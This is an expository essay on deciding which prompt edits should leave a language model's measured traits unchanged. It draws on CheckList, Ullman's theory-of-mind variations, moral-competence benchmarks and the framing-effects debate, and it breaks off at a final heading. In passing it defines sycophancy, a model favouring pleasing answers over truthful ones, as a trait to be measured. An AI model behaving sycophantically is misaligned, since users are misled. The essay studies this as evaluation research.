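# Deciding which prompt changes count as meaning-preserving in tests of model dispositions

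## What a reworded prompt is meant to test

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text, called a prompt, and produce text in reply. Researchers use prompts to find out what a model can do and what it is inclined to do. These inclinations are called dispositions, or traits. For example, researchers test whether a model tells users unwelcome truths, becomes cautious when a request could hurt somebody, or would sacrifice one person to save five.

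A model's answer to a single question may reflect the trait being tested, or it may reflect the wording, layout and order of options in the prompt. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, opens with an example. Takemoto gave GPT models a set of moral dilemmas and reported that, much like people, they favoured saving more lives and favoured humans over animals. When Oh and Demberg changed the names of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed. Turning the instruction to answer in one word into a question also changed the judgments. A moral preference should not depend on how the options are labelled, so Takemoto's study was not measuring only a preference about lives.

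Testers therefore put what they take to be the same question in several forms and look for what stays the same, assuming that it comes from the model and not from the phrasing. Psychologists do something similar with questionnaires. Lin uses their term, parallel-forms reliability, for the consistency of scores across prompts that mean the same thing, and distinguishes it from test–retest reliability, the stability of scores when testers repeat exactly the same prompt. The method is only as good as the decision about which prompts mean the same thing.

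Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model is honest with amateur writers. The tester shows the model a hundred weak short stories, one at a time, and asks whether each is (A) ready to publish or (B) not ready.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition, or trait | A tendency of a model to respond in a certain way under stated conditions | Calling a weak story weak when its writer asks for a verdict |
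| Edit | Any change to a prompt between two runs of a test | Adding a sentence, or deleting a comma |
| Irrelevant edit | An edit that, given the definition of the trait, should leave the measured response unchanged | Listing "not ready" before "ready to publish" |
| Relevant edit | An edit that, given the definition of the trait, may or should change the response | Replacing the weak story with a good one |
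| Invariance set | All the edits that a test treats as irrelevant | Option order, option labels and spacing, if the tester has put those on the list |
| Flip rate | The share of cases in which an edit changes the model's verdict | Reversing the options changes the verdict on 12 of the 100 stories: 12% |
| Sampling noise | Variation in a model's answers when exactly the same prompt runs again | Twenty runs of one prompt yield "not ready" seventeen times and "ready" three times |

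Sampling noise exists because a model usually picks each next word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero the model always picks the most probable word, but at higher settings two runs of the same prompt can end differently. A flip rate of 12% therefore means little until the tester knows how often the verdict changes with no edit. Lin reports a much higher rate from Oh and Demberg's work, in which changes to option labels and similar details could alter a model's answer more than 70% of the time.

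Some edits don't fit clearly into either class. If an edit adds that the writer is twelve years old and the model softens its verdict, one researcher will count the change as a lapse in honesty, and another will count it as tact that is compatible with honesty. A disputed edit is one that competent researchers classify differently for the same trait.

### Tests that expect no change and tests that expect one

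A tester can learn as much from edits that should change a model's answers as from edits that should not, such as reversing the options. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) used both kinds in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*. They gave several language models questions from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire on matters such as the importance of family. To test edits that should not change the answers, they reversed the option labels, so that "Very important" stood beside D instead of A, or replaced the letters with digits. They then measured how often the final answer differed between two runs and called this the mismatch rate, which is the same as the flip rate. To test an edit that should change the answers, they added a persona from a particular country and checked whether the model's answers moved towards those that people in that country had given. The models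 did poorly on both tests. Their answers varied a good deal with the format, whichever of three methods the researchers used to extract them, and the country made little difference to the models' free-text answers.

Shen and colleagues use an extreme case to explain why the second kind is needed. If a scoring method assigned equal probability to every option, whatever the question, no edit would change its results. It would be as robust as a measure of a model's values could be, but it would carry no information about those values.

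In work on language models, the distinction between the two kinds of test goes back to *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software such as programs that sort tweets into positive and negative. In an invariance test, the tester makes an edit that preserves the correct label and expects the same prediction. In a directional expectation test, the tester makes an edit that should change the label in a known way. Ribeiro and colleagues took the idea from metamorphic testing in software engineering, which checks how a program's outputs relate to one another. A tester who doesn't know the right output may still know that two outputs should match, or that one should be higher. This suits the study of dispositions well, since there is often no answer key for how a model should rank family against work, but it seems clear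 that the letter beside an option should not determine the ranking.

In one of their examples, swapping Cuba for Canada in a tweet to an airline should not change the sentiment, but Google's commercial sentiment service failed this test in 20.8% of cases. In another, adding "You are lame." to the end of a tweet should not make it more positive, and the same service failed tests of this kind in 34.6% of cases.

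CheckList includes two kinds of test that use practically the same edit but differ in whether the right answer changes. The task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. If the tester replaces "Hillary Clinton" with "Nicole Perez" in both questions, the right answer stays the same. If the tester replaces a name in only one of them, the questions are about different people and no longer match. BERT, a language model of the period, failed 11.8% of the first kind of test and 35.1% of the second. Whether a name swap is relevant therefore depends on the task. For duplicate questions, the task is clear enough that few people would argue about which edits are relevant, but for a trait such as honesty, somebody has to define the trait first.

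The two kinds of test also score an unchanged answer in opposite ways. It passes when the tester expects no change and fails when the tester expects one, so putting an edit on the wrong list can turn a mistake into a pass.

### A small edit that changes the right answer

Even a change of a word or two can matter, so edits shouldn't be sorted by size alone. The best-known example comes from research on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. Psychologists often test it with a false-belief story, in which a character doesn't know something the reader knows. Kosinski had given GPT-3.5 a story in which Sam finds a bag full of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". She cannot see inside the bag and reads the label, so she should believe it contains chocolate. The model gave that word a probability of 99%.

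Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made the bag transparent plastic. Sam can now see the popcorn, so the right answer is popcorn. GPT-3.5 still gave chocolate a probability of 95% and popcorn 0%.

Ullman had in effect run a directional test, and the model failed it by giving the same answer as before. If someone had put the change from opaque to transparent in an invariance set, GPT-3.5 would have received a perfect stability score on this story, while a reader who noticed that the plastic was transparent and changed their answer would have counted as unstable.

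Ullman's paper also contains an accidental edit that should have been irrelevant. An earlier version reported that the model failed a second question about the transparent bag, in which the story goes on to say that Sam is delighted with her find and the model has to fill in what she loves eating. Ullman later traced that result, as far as he could tell, to a stray double space in the prompt. With a single space, the model favoured popcorn, at 58% to 36%. With the double space, it favoured chocolate, at 53%. The extra space changed this answer even though a sentence that should have changed the model's answer to the other question had not.

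These results come from one story and one model, but the larger finding held up. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) ran fourteen transparent-container stories twenty times each, which gave them an error rate for each story rather than a single answer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both chose the correct one of two options only about 20% of the time. Replacing "transparent" with "see-through" made no significant difference, as expected of a near-synonym. GPT-4's accuracy rose to about 90% when they added a sentence in which the character looks at the container and recognizes what is inside, but reached only 27% when the added sentence had her recognize what the label says instead. The two sentences differ in only a couple of words. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 often failed to infer that a character who sees a thing recognizes it.

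On a charitable reading, such alterations may be trivial in the sense that anybody with the ability being tested would answer correctly both before and after them, even though the correct answer changes. Ullman seems to mean this when he writes that the changes should not matter to an entity that has theory of mind. An invariance test is stricter because it requires the answer itself to stay the same. These two senses of "trivial" are easy to confuse, and Ullman comes close to confusing them. In another of his stories, a trusted friend tells Sam that the bag holds popcorn, which makes popcorn the right answer again, and Ullman takes the model's failure there as a sign of sensitivity to "small irrelevant perturbations".

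Later writers have inherited the ambiguity. Lin lists the change from an opaque container to a transparent one among "seemingly trivial scenario alterations", in a passage on prompt hypersensitivity that begins with punctuation, spacing and option labels. He adds that the problem extends beyond formatting, and he correctly reports that performance fails. But a reader could easily conclude that a story about a transparent bag is a parallel form of a story about an opaque one, which it is not. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) goes further and describes Ullman's alterations as ones that leave the answer unchanged for a human, which is wrong for the transparent bag. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) correctly notes that the accurate answer in the story with the trusted friend is now popcorn.

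Even in the charitable sense, "trivial" was an untested guess about people. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) cites an experiment by Strachan and colleagues in which people also did worse on the altered stories, though the models did significantly worse than the people. The altered stories require more than reasoning about beliefs. A reader has to know what transparency implies and apply that knowledge to what Sam thinks, and a failure at either step would look like a failure of theory of mind.

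GPT-3.5's answer about the bag is now dated. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's patterns because newer models may have been trained on the originals. On the transparent container with a false label, GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1 and Claude with reasoning turned on all got full marks, while Claude without reasoning got half.

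Models have had more trouble with another pair of Ullman's edits. In these stories, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box while John is away. Ullman made the containers transparent, or put the cat *on* them instead of *in* them, so that John could see it when he returned. On the new versions that de Haan and colleagues wrote, every model scored zero for both edits, except that GPT-5 earned half marks for the transparent containers. This is weak evidence about the models, since there were only two items for each kind of edit, but it does show that judging an edit by its length is unsafe. De Haan and colleagues conclude that these two edits "are not really trivial", because a reader has to picture the scene to see what has changed.

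One might even dispute the answer key. Ullman's main version of the story with transparent containers never says that John looks around, and it ends by saying that he does not know what happened while he was away. A reader who expects him to look first where he left the cat is not obviously mistaken. Ullman reports that GPT-3.5 still erred when he added that John looks carefully around the room, which answers the objection for that model. But the objection is about what the story means, so running more models on it would not settle the matter.

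The same holds for any edit and any trait. If a model's answers never change under an edit, either the edit is irrelevant and the model is steady, or the edit is relevant and the model has missed it. If the answers change often, either the model is fragile or it has responded to something that matters. The flip rate is the same on both readings, so the choice between them depends on the tester's judgment, made before the first run, of whether the edit is relevant. The test can't show whether that judgment is correct. Anyone can check it in the popcorn example by thinking about clear plastic, but for a trait like honesty or caution, the judgment has to come from an account of what the trait is.

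## Defining the trait before choosing the edits

A tester can sort edits after defining the trait as a rule that links features of a situation to a response. In the test with the hundred weak stories, the rule might be that when a writer asks for a verdict, the model gives the verdict that the story's quality supports. Quality is the only feature in this rule, so everything else about the prompt is irrelevant, including the writer's age. A tester who thinks honesty leaves room for tact towards children would include age in the rule, and adding that the writer is twelve would then no longer belong in the invariance set.

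Let x be a prompt and f₁(x), …, fₙ(x) the values of the features in the rule. The rule is R(x) = g(f₁(x), …, fₙ(x)), where g turns those values into the response a model with the trait would give. An edit e turns x into a new prompt, e(x). If fᵢ(e(x)) = fᵢ(x) for every feature, then R(e(x)) = R(x), and the edit is irrelevant for that prompt. The invariance set contains the edits that meet this condition for every prompt in the test. Swapping one story for another meets the condition only when the two stories are equally good.

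A tester needs to define the model's response as carefully as the features of the prompt. Suppose a model tells both an adult and a twelve-year-old that their stories are not ready, but tells the child more gently. The tester will see no change if they record only the verdict, but a large one if they score bluntness.

The rule also describes what a model with the trait does, which may differ from what a good model does. Oh and Demberg, in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, describe sycophancy as favoring answers that appeal to people over truthful ones. A rule for sycophancy therefore has to mention what the user believes or wants to hear. An edit that reveals the user's opinion is relevant to this trait, even though a model free of sycophancy would ignore it.

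### Four traits and five edits

The table shows this method applied to five edits: telling the model to answer as a gruff sea captain, mentioning that the user is a nurse, adding "please" and "thank you", translating the prompt into Spanish, and adding that somebody's life depends on the answer. In personality psychology, agreeableness means warmth and willingness to cooperate.

| | Honesty about facts | Sycophancy | Caution | Agreeableness |
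|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | Asked a factual question, the model gives the answer that its evidence supports | The model's answer moves towards the opinion the user seems to hold | The model checks, warns or declines more as harm becomes likelier or worse | The model is as warm and accommodating as its role and the user's manner call for |
| **Persona: sea captain** | Irrelevant: a gruff answer can be as true as a gentle one | Irrelevant: the captain's manner gives no hint of the user's opinion | Irrelevant: a gruff voice puts nobody in more danger | Relevant: the role calls for less warmth |
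| **Speaker identity: nurse** | Irrelevant: the facts are the same for a nurse | Relevant: a user's job hints at her opinions, for instance on vaccines | Relevant: a nurse can safely use information that might endanger a layperson | Irrelevant: her job is neither the model's role nor her manner |
| **Politeness: "please"** | Irrelevant: courtesy does not alter a fact | Irrelevant: "please" does not show which answer the user favours | Irrelevant: a polite request can lead to as much harm as a curt one | Relevant: the user's manner is in the rule |
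| **Language: Spanish** | Irrelevant: the facts are the same in every language | Relevant: in a question about a disputed territory, the language hints at the user's side | Irrelevant: the danger is the same | Relevant: the translator must choose a formal or informal "you", which alters the user's manner |
| **Stakes: a life depends on it** | Irrelevant: a fact does not depend on what hangs on it | Irrelevant: danger gives no hint of the user's opinion | Relevant: the severity of harm is in the rule | Irrelevant: stakes change neither the role nor the user's manner |

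No edit is classified the same way in all four columns, so a tester can't use one list of harmless edits for every trait. The entries also depend on the details of each edit. If the persona were a flat-earther instead of a sea captain, a false statement about the earth's shape might be good acting, and the tester would have to decide whether the honesty rule covers lines spoken in character.

A researcher could reasonably reject some of these entries. For example, one who thinks an honest answer includes an honest statement of confidence might expect a model to check its answer more carefully when a life depends on it, and so to report a different level of confidence. That researcher would be using a different rule for honesty, and writing down both rules would make the disagreement easier to settle.

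### An edit can change the meaning and still be irrelevant

Adding "I'm a nurse" to the prompt "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?" changes the prompt's meaning, because it adds a fact about the user. The correct answer is still 100 °C, so the addition is irrelevant in a test of factual honesty.

An edit can also preserve meaning and still be relevant to a trait. For example, the table lists a good Spanish translation of a request as relevant to agreeableness. We can judge whether an edit preserves meaning from the two prompts alone, but we also need the rule to judge whether it is irrelevant to a trait.

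A tester who allows only paraphrases into the invariance set can miss serious failures. A model that gave true answers to nurses and false ones to plumbers would pass every paraphrase test, since no paraphrase would change the user's job. To catch this failure, the tester has to change the job and require the same factual claim. The model may still explain more to the plumber, so the tester should compare the claims and not the whole answers.

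The user's job matters when it determines which question they are asking. "How long does a stroke last?" is probably about an illness if a nurse asks it, and about an oar if a rowing coach does. The rule for honesty includes the question, so adding the job is a relevant edit here. A tester therefore cannot approve "mentions the user's profession" for every item without reading each one.

### What counts as noise depends on the theory

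Flip rates are what philosophers of science call theory-laden, meaning that what an observer reports depends on what the observer already believes. Suppose two testers add life-and-death stakes to a hundred requests, and the model becomes more careful in forty of them. One tester defines caution as a fixed habit of giving warnings and reports that the habit is unstable in 40% of cases. The other defines caution as a response to danger, so she counts the forty changes as evidence of caution and worries about the sixty responses that didn't change.

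Tests often build in a theory of the trait before anyone calculates a score. *Governing AI through character*, an analysis of Anthropic's public texts, points out that words such as "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" mean different things to different groups. It argues that the company's choice of principles, prompts, labels and thresholds often already reflects its own judgments. Research on moral competence has a similar problem. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of that research, finds that benchmarks define the trait differently and so lead to different conclusions about what models can do.

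Which edits count as irrelevant depends on how the tester defines the trait. Some definitions are still better than others, but this dependence creates a risk of circular reasoning. Suppose a tester tries ten edits on a model that seems honest. Seven leave its verdicts unchanged and three change them. The tester assumes that an honest model would have kept to its answer unless the question had changed, and so drops those three edits from the invariance set. The flip rate on the remaining seven is zero, and the tester concludes that the model's honesty is stable. This is circular because the tester used the model's unchanged verdicts to choose the edits, then used those edits to show that its verdicts don't change. Almost any model could pass a test run this way. A sceptic could make the opposite mistake by trying edits until one changed the verdict and then calling that edit irrelevant.

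### Ways out of the circle

One remedy is for the tester to write down, before the first run, why each edit is irrelevant, using only the rule and the prompt. If a surprising result later reveals a real flaw in an edit, the tester can still remove that edit, but should give a reason that doesn't mention the model's answer and apply the same reason to the edits the model passed.

A ready-made questionnaire fixes even more in advance. In *Behavioral Coherence*, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues warn that evaluators who write their own prompts can build their account of a trait into the wording, so the evaluation may "recover the structure it supplied". They instead used a 20-item scale of abortion stigma that other researchers had developed with American clinic patients, and kept its wording, response options and scoring rules. Five language models completed it in the role of 627 invented people.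 Of the scale's four dimensions, most of the models scored highest on worries about other people's judgment, while the patients scored lowest on it.

So the method can produce results that contradict the expected pattern, which a circular test can't do. That doesn't show that the scale's makers had the right theory. A mismatch also needs interpretation. Five reproductive-health experts who reviewed the results noted that someone can feel little guilt and still fear how others will react.

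Agreement between unlike methods is a different kind of evidence, because a quirk of one method is less likely to turn up in the other. MINT Lab's overview describes a study in which Nunes and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 two questionnaires about morality, one on abstract values and the other on concrete acts. Within each questionnaire, the models' answers were about as consistent as people's. But a model's scores on one explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in its scores on the other, compared with 17% to 38% for people. A tester who used only one questionnaire would have found what looked like a stable set of values.

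The low agreement is evidence that the two sets of answers do not reflect a single trait, but it does not show which questionnaire is at fault, if either is. Both questionnaires are based on Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness and loyalty. High agreement would therefore have been less informative than it sounds, because both questionnaires could share the theory's mistakes.

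The most demanding remedy is to use the test score to predict behaviour outside the test. If a model's caution is real, its score should help predict what it does when a user asks it to delete files or recommend a dose, in situations the tester did not use to define or adjust the test. The tester cannot guarantee that such a prediction will succeed through decisions about edits.

Sharma and colleagues tried something close to this. In people, stigma is related to how openly they talk about an abortion, so the researchers also asked the models how open each invented person would be. The models mostly described the person as extremely secretive, whatever pattern of stigma they had given that person. The stigma scores therefore did little to predict even a closely related answer.

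According to Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, a team led by the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind tested 18 models and found that prompts could shift their measured personality traits and alter how they completed certain tasks. This connects questionnaire scores to other behaviour, but it is only weak evidence of a lasting trait, because an instruction to be agreeable may explain both the change in score and the change in how the model does the task. A better test would measure a model's agreeableness without any such instruction, then use that score to predict how the model will treat users in ordinary work.

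Prediction still requires a theory, because someone must decide which behaviour outside the test counts as agreeable. But if testers name that behaviour in advance, they can turn out to be wrong about it, which can't happen if they choose edits by their results.

### When telling relevant from irrelevant is the trait

To test a model for honesty or caution, a tester decides which features of a prompt matter and then checks whether the model responds to them. Moral competence differs because deciding which features matter is a large part of the trait. The tester's list of relevant and irrelevant edits becomes the answer key, and the tester needs moral competence to write it.

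Haas and colleagues made this ability central to their proposal in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, explained the argument to UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news service. Moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that has learned the usual test questions and their published commentaries can perform well without competence, just as a student can copy the right answer from a neighbour.

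Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling these two apart the facsimile problem. They propose using unfamiliar cases in which the familiar response would be wrong. OKDIARIO's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, a Spanish news report on the article, describes a case in which a father donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The case resembles incest but raises different moral considerations. A model that treats it as incest may be reacting to words associated with a taboo.

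They also want testers to vary many details of one scenario, some morally relevant and some not. For example, deceiving a spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually acceptable when the purpose is a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its judgment when the deceit is for a surprise party and keep it when only the day changes. This combines the two kinds of test that Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished.

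Choosing the details is harder where moral views differ. May and his co-authors note that morality can vary substantially across domains and cultures, and suggest that culturally specific tests may be necessary. A family relationship that changes what somebody owes in one culture may make little difference in another, so an edit to it would be relevant in only one version of the test.

Few existing tests give a model much chance to show this ability. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. Only 23 evaluated how models pick out or weigh morally relevant features, and almost all of those used scenarios in which the writer had already highlighted the features. The survey found just one paper that gave models a raw stream of information to sort through.

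*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) explains how writers of short moral scenarios separate relevant details from irrelevant ones in advance. These writers leave out the weather and the furniture, use loaded verbs such as "steal" and "lie", and end with an explicit dilemma. Readers also assume that a writer mentions things for a reason, so whatever remains seems to matter.

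They ran two experiments to find out how much this helps models. In the first, they gave twelve scenarios from published datasets to six models and to people without training in philosophy. Each respondent identified the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a judgment and named any further information they would want. Then 590 assessors, who weren't told which answers came from models, compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

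The second experiment used new scenarios from an unpublished collection. GPT-4o rewrote them to remove morally loaded language and surround the relevant features with irrelevant details, and an independent moral philosopher chose the best twelve. The researchers added answers from professional philosophers and recruited 586 assessors.

The table gives the scores for identifying relevant features, where zero is the level of the untrained people in the same experiment. A score of 0.33 means that assessors would prefer the model's answer to the human one about 58% of the time, and a score of −0.35 means they would prefer it about 41% of the time.

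| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | No significant difference from people |
| o1 | 0.24 | No significant difference from people |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | −0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference from people | No significant difference from people |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference from people | −0.21 |

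In the first experiment, no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks. In the second, three models did worse than people at identifying relevant features, and two of those, Claude and Gemini, also did worse at weighting them. Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard scenarios may overestimate models' moral reasoning because the writers have already separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones.

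That explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate it. The second set of scenarios was new to the models, used plainer language and contained more clutter, and any of these changes could have lowered the scores. The human answers also came from different people than in the first set, so a model's score could have fallen because those answers were better. In both experiments, the researchers used the best of several human answers to each scenario but only the first answer from each model, which favours the humans.

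The assessors' judgment also matters because it replaced an answer key. They did not rate the philosophers above the untrained people on any task. Kilov and colleagues take this to suggest that the untrained people reasoned about as well as the philosophers, but the assessors may also have been unable to recognise a better list of morally relevant features.

In a later study by an overlapping team, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested models on the same scenarios with and without the clutter. They wrote 1,000 scenarios with the help of language models and asked eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features. They then added irrelevant details, an unrelated short narrative or an old chat history, and asked again. A separate program scored how similar the two lists were in meaning,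 with 1 as the maximum. Average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across models, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated scenarios.

These results are much more favourable to the models, but they don't show full stability. The clutter often changed the number of features a model listed. The researchers think this mostly reflects how finely the models divided the same content, but they acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to detect a moral change. The comparison with unrelated scenarios also sets a low bar, because a list could lose one important consideration and still look far more like the original than like a list about another dilemma. Comparing two runs of the same uncluttered scenario would show how much of the remaining difference is sampling noise. The researchers also point out that a model could score perfectly by giving the same generic list every time.

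Their method avoids asking one language model to grade another's moral sensitivity, which they compare to having students "mark each other's homework". But somebody still has to decide that the added details are irrelevant. Two experts checked this for thirty scenarios and agreed almost completely. Some of the details could matter morally in other circumstances, so the experts had to work out what mattered in each scenario rather than just look for trivia such as the weather. This is the same ability that the test is meant to measure in the models.

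## When two wordings ask the same question

Almost any rule for a trait includes the question the tester asks the model. In the test with the hundred weak stories, "Is this story ready to publish?" and "Is this story ready for publication?" plainly ask the same thing. "Should I publish this story?" is harder to classify. A beginner might have good reason to post a weak story online for practice, so a model can call the story unready and still advise its author to post it. A tester who counted that as a flip would be treating two different questions as one.

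### Three standards of sameness

Researchers who call two wordings "equivalent" may have any of three standards in mind.

| Standard | When two wordings meet it | A pair that meets it | A pair that fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same truth conditions, or logical equivalence | Each is true in exactly the circumstances in which the other is true | "85% of patients survive five years" and "15% of patients die within five years" | "You may publish this story" and "You should publish this story" |
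| Same request | Both ask the listener to do the same thing | "Can you tell me whether it's ready?" and "Tell me whether it's ready" | "Is it ready?" and "It's ready, isn't it?" |
| Information equivalence | A listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from the speaker's use of one and not the other | "Ready to publish" and "ready for publication" | "85% of patients survive five years" and "15% of patients die within five years" |

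Questions are not true or false, so a tester who applies the truth-conditions standard to them has to check whether the same facts always make the same answer right for both wordings. "Is it ready?" and "It's ready, isn't it?" pass this test, because if the story is good, "yes" is the right answer to both. But someone who adds "isn't it?" is asking for confirmation.

The sentences about survival and death appear twice in the table because they are logically equivalent but not information-equivalent. A doctor who mentions survival may be hinting that the treatment works better than most. Psychologists and philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether people should ignore such differences in wording.

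### The dispute about framing effects

The best-known experiment is by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, and Sher and McKenzie describe it in *Framing Effects*, an encyclopedia entry. One group of participants read that a disease would probably kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. The first would certainly save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, which also comes to 200 on average. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would certainly die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Participants tended to prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

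Tversky and Kahneman held that equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same decision, a principle called description invariance. They considered it so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it. They concluded that no single theory can describe both how people choose and how people ought to choose, because people reliably violate this principle.

Sher and McKenzie replied that this analysis leaves out the speaker. People don't pick their words at random, so a listener can learn something from the choice. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, illustrate this with a research team that had completed 50 projects, 30 of them successfully. In an earlier experiment, participants gave the team more money when they read about its 30 successes than when they read about its 20 failures. Sher and McKenzie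 then told participants that a team was either very impressive or very unimpressive and asked them to describe its record to a manager. Participants were more likely to mention successes when the team was impressive. A manager who hears about successes therefore has some evidence that the speaker thinks well of the team, and a reason to fund it more generously. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage.

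Leong and colleagues tested whether such inferences could produce a framing effect by themselves. Participants rated a basketball player more highly when they read that he had "made 40%" of his shots than when they read that he had "missed 60%". A second group estimated how well a typical player shoots, and gave lower estimates after reading "made". A third group saw both of the player's figures and an estimate from someone in the second group. They rated the player more highly when that person had read "made". The inference about typical players was enough to reproduce the effect even though everyone in the third group read the same description of the player.

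In another experiment, Leong and colleagues found that people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller effect. They had no general resistance to framing, since they were as susceptible to it as everyone else in a medical question about survival and death. They presumably knew how well players usually shoot, so they needed a hint less.

A tester can usually check logical equivalence by reading two sentences carefully. *Framing Effects* points out that checking information equivalence also requires evidence about how people talk. This matters for language models because they are trained on text whose writers chose their words for reasons. A tester who generates two wordings with a script knows that the choice between them carries no information, but the model has no access to that fact. If it rates a treatment lower when the prompt mentions deaths, the rating may reflect an inference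 that would be reasonable in a conversation with a doctor.

McKenzie and colleagues also object that description invariance assumes a rational person always has a complete ranking of the options. Suppose someone judges jobs by interest and pay, and considers one point on interest worth between two and three points on pay. They would prefer a job that scores 5 on both to one that scores 4 on interest and 6 on pay, because one extra point on pay can't make up for the lost point on interest. But if the second job scored 7.5 on pay, the extra 2.5 points might or might not be enough. The person has no ranking of these two jobs, so they could choose differently after reading different descriptions of them without making a mistake either time.

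The framing debate is about whether people are rational when they choose differently under different wordings, while a test of a disposition is about whether a response is stable. A good defence of the person's rationality therefore doesn't help a tester who wants to attribute a trait. A model with no settled ranking of two options may reasonably choose differently when the wording changes, but the tester still can't report that it prefers one of them.

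### Recognising the same thing under two descriptions

Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, keeps the principle but argues that two matters need settling before anyone can say a person has violated it. One is whether the person recognises that the descriptions are equivalent. Fisher imagines a history student who admires Cicero's speeches but is unimpressed by Tully's, not realising that both names refer to the same Roman. The student lacks knowledge, but his opinions are not incoherent.

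However, ignorance alone does not excuse a different evaluation. Fisher's other example is a customer who tries on a yellow dress without knowing that Givenchy made it. If she would rate its fit more highly when the shop assistant calls it "the Givenchy one", she is being a snob, since she has already felt how it fits. A different evaluation is reasonable only if the person thinks the descriptions might refer to different things, and if the difference would bear on what they are evaluating.

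This can happen even with numbers. A reader may take "made 40% of his shots" to mean at least 40%, and "missed 60%" to mean at least 60%. Only the first wording then allows that the player made more than 40%. Fisher cites evidence that people who read numbers this way are more prone to framing effects, but also studies showing that this reading can't fully explain those effects.

The principle also depends on what counts as the same object. If a player's performance is just the share of shots he made, both sentences describe one performance. If it includes how he compares with other players, they may describe two. Fisher leaves this open by wording the principle so that people may respond to relevant differences in context as well as in the object. A tester who asks whether a story is ready to publish faces the same choice, because "ready" could refer to the story's quality or to how it compares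 with what magazines usually receive.

### What defenders of invariance can reply

Kahneman and Tversky answered the complaint that somebody must decide which descriptions are equivalent by leaving that judgment to the decision maker. If a person considers both versions and sees no difference that would justify choosing differently, they should choose the same way in both. A researcher using this test needs no theory of equivalence and holds people only to their own standard. Kahneman and Tversky also claimed that people who show framing effects wish they didn't.

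McKenzie and colleagues note that the evidence for this claim was anecdotal. Frisch asked participants who had shown the effect in the disease problem whether the two versions called for the same treatment, and 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said they did. In an unpublished study by McKenzie and colleagues, 45% of participants rated ground beef differently when it was described as "15% fat" instead of "85% lean". On average, those participants thought it slightly reasonable to rate the two differently, and reading arguments on both sides hardly changed their view.

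Fisher also objects to the test because reading two descriptions side by side, rather than one alone, may change how a person understands them. Someone who took "40%" to mean "at least 40%" might switch to "exactly 40%" on seeing both sentences together. Similarly, if a tester shows a model both prompts and asks whether they mean the same thing, the answer is useful evidence, but it doesn't establish how the model interpreted each prompt separately.

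The disease problem gives defenders of invariance a better reply. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that information leakage explains people's choices in it. Both programmes are described in terms of lives saved, so the speaker's choice of those terms would have to favour the certain programme over the other, and it isn't clear how it could.

Defenders can also point to choices that are bad in combination. Suppose someone takes a certain gain of $49 over a 50% chance of gaining $100, and then takes a 50% chance of losing $100 over a certain loss of $50. People show the same caution about gains and willingness to gamble over losses in the disease problem. Together, the two choices give the person equal chances of gaining $49 and losing $51. The rejected options would have given them equal chances of gaining $50 and losing $50, which is $1 better either way. Kahneman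 and Tversky found this kind of pattern in an experiment. McKenzie and colleagues accept that it reveals an error, even if preferences are incomplete and wordings leak information, but they doubt that such cases are common outside the laboratory.

The case for leakage is therefore strong when a description concerns a single attribute, such as a success rate, but weak for the disease problem. Combined choices are also attractive for testing models because the tester doesn't have to decide whether two wordings are equivalent. The tester only has to show that the model's answers, taken together, leave it worse off by any standard.

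### "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?"

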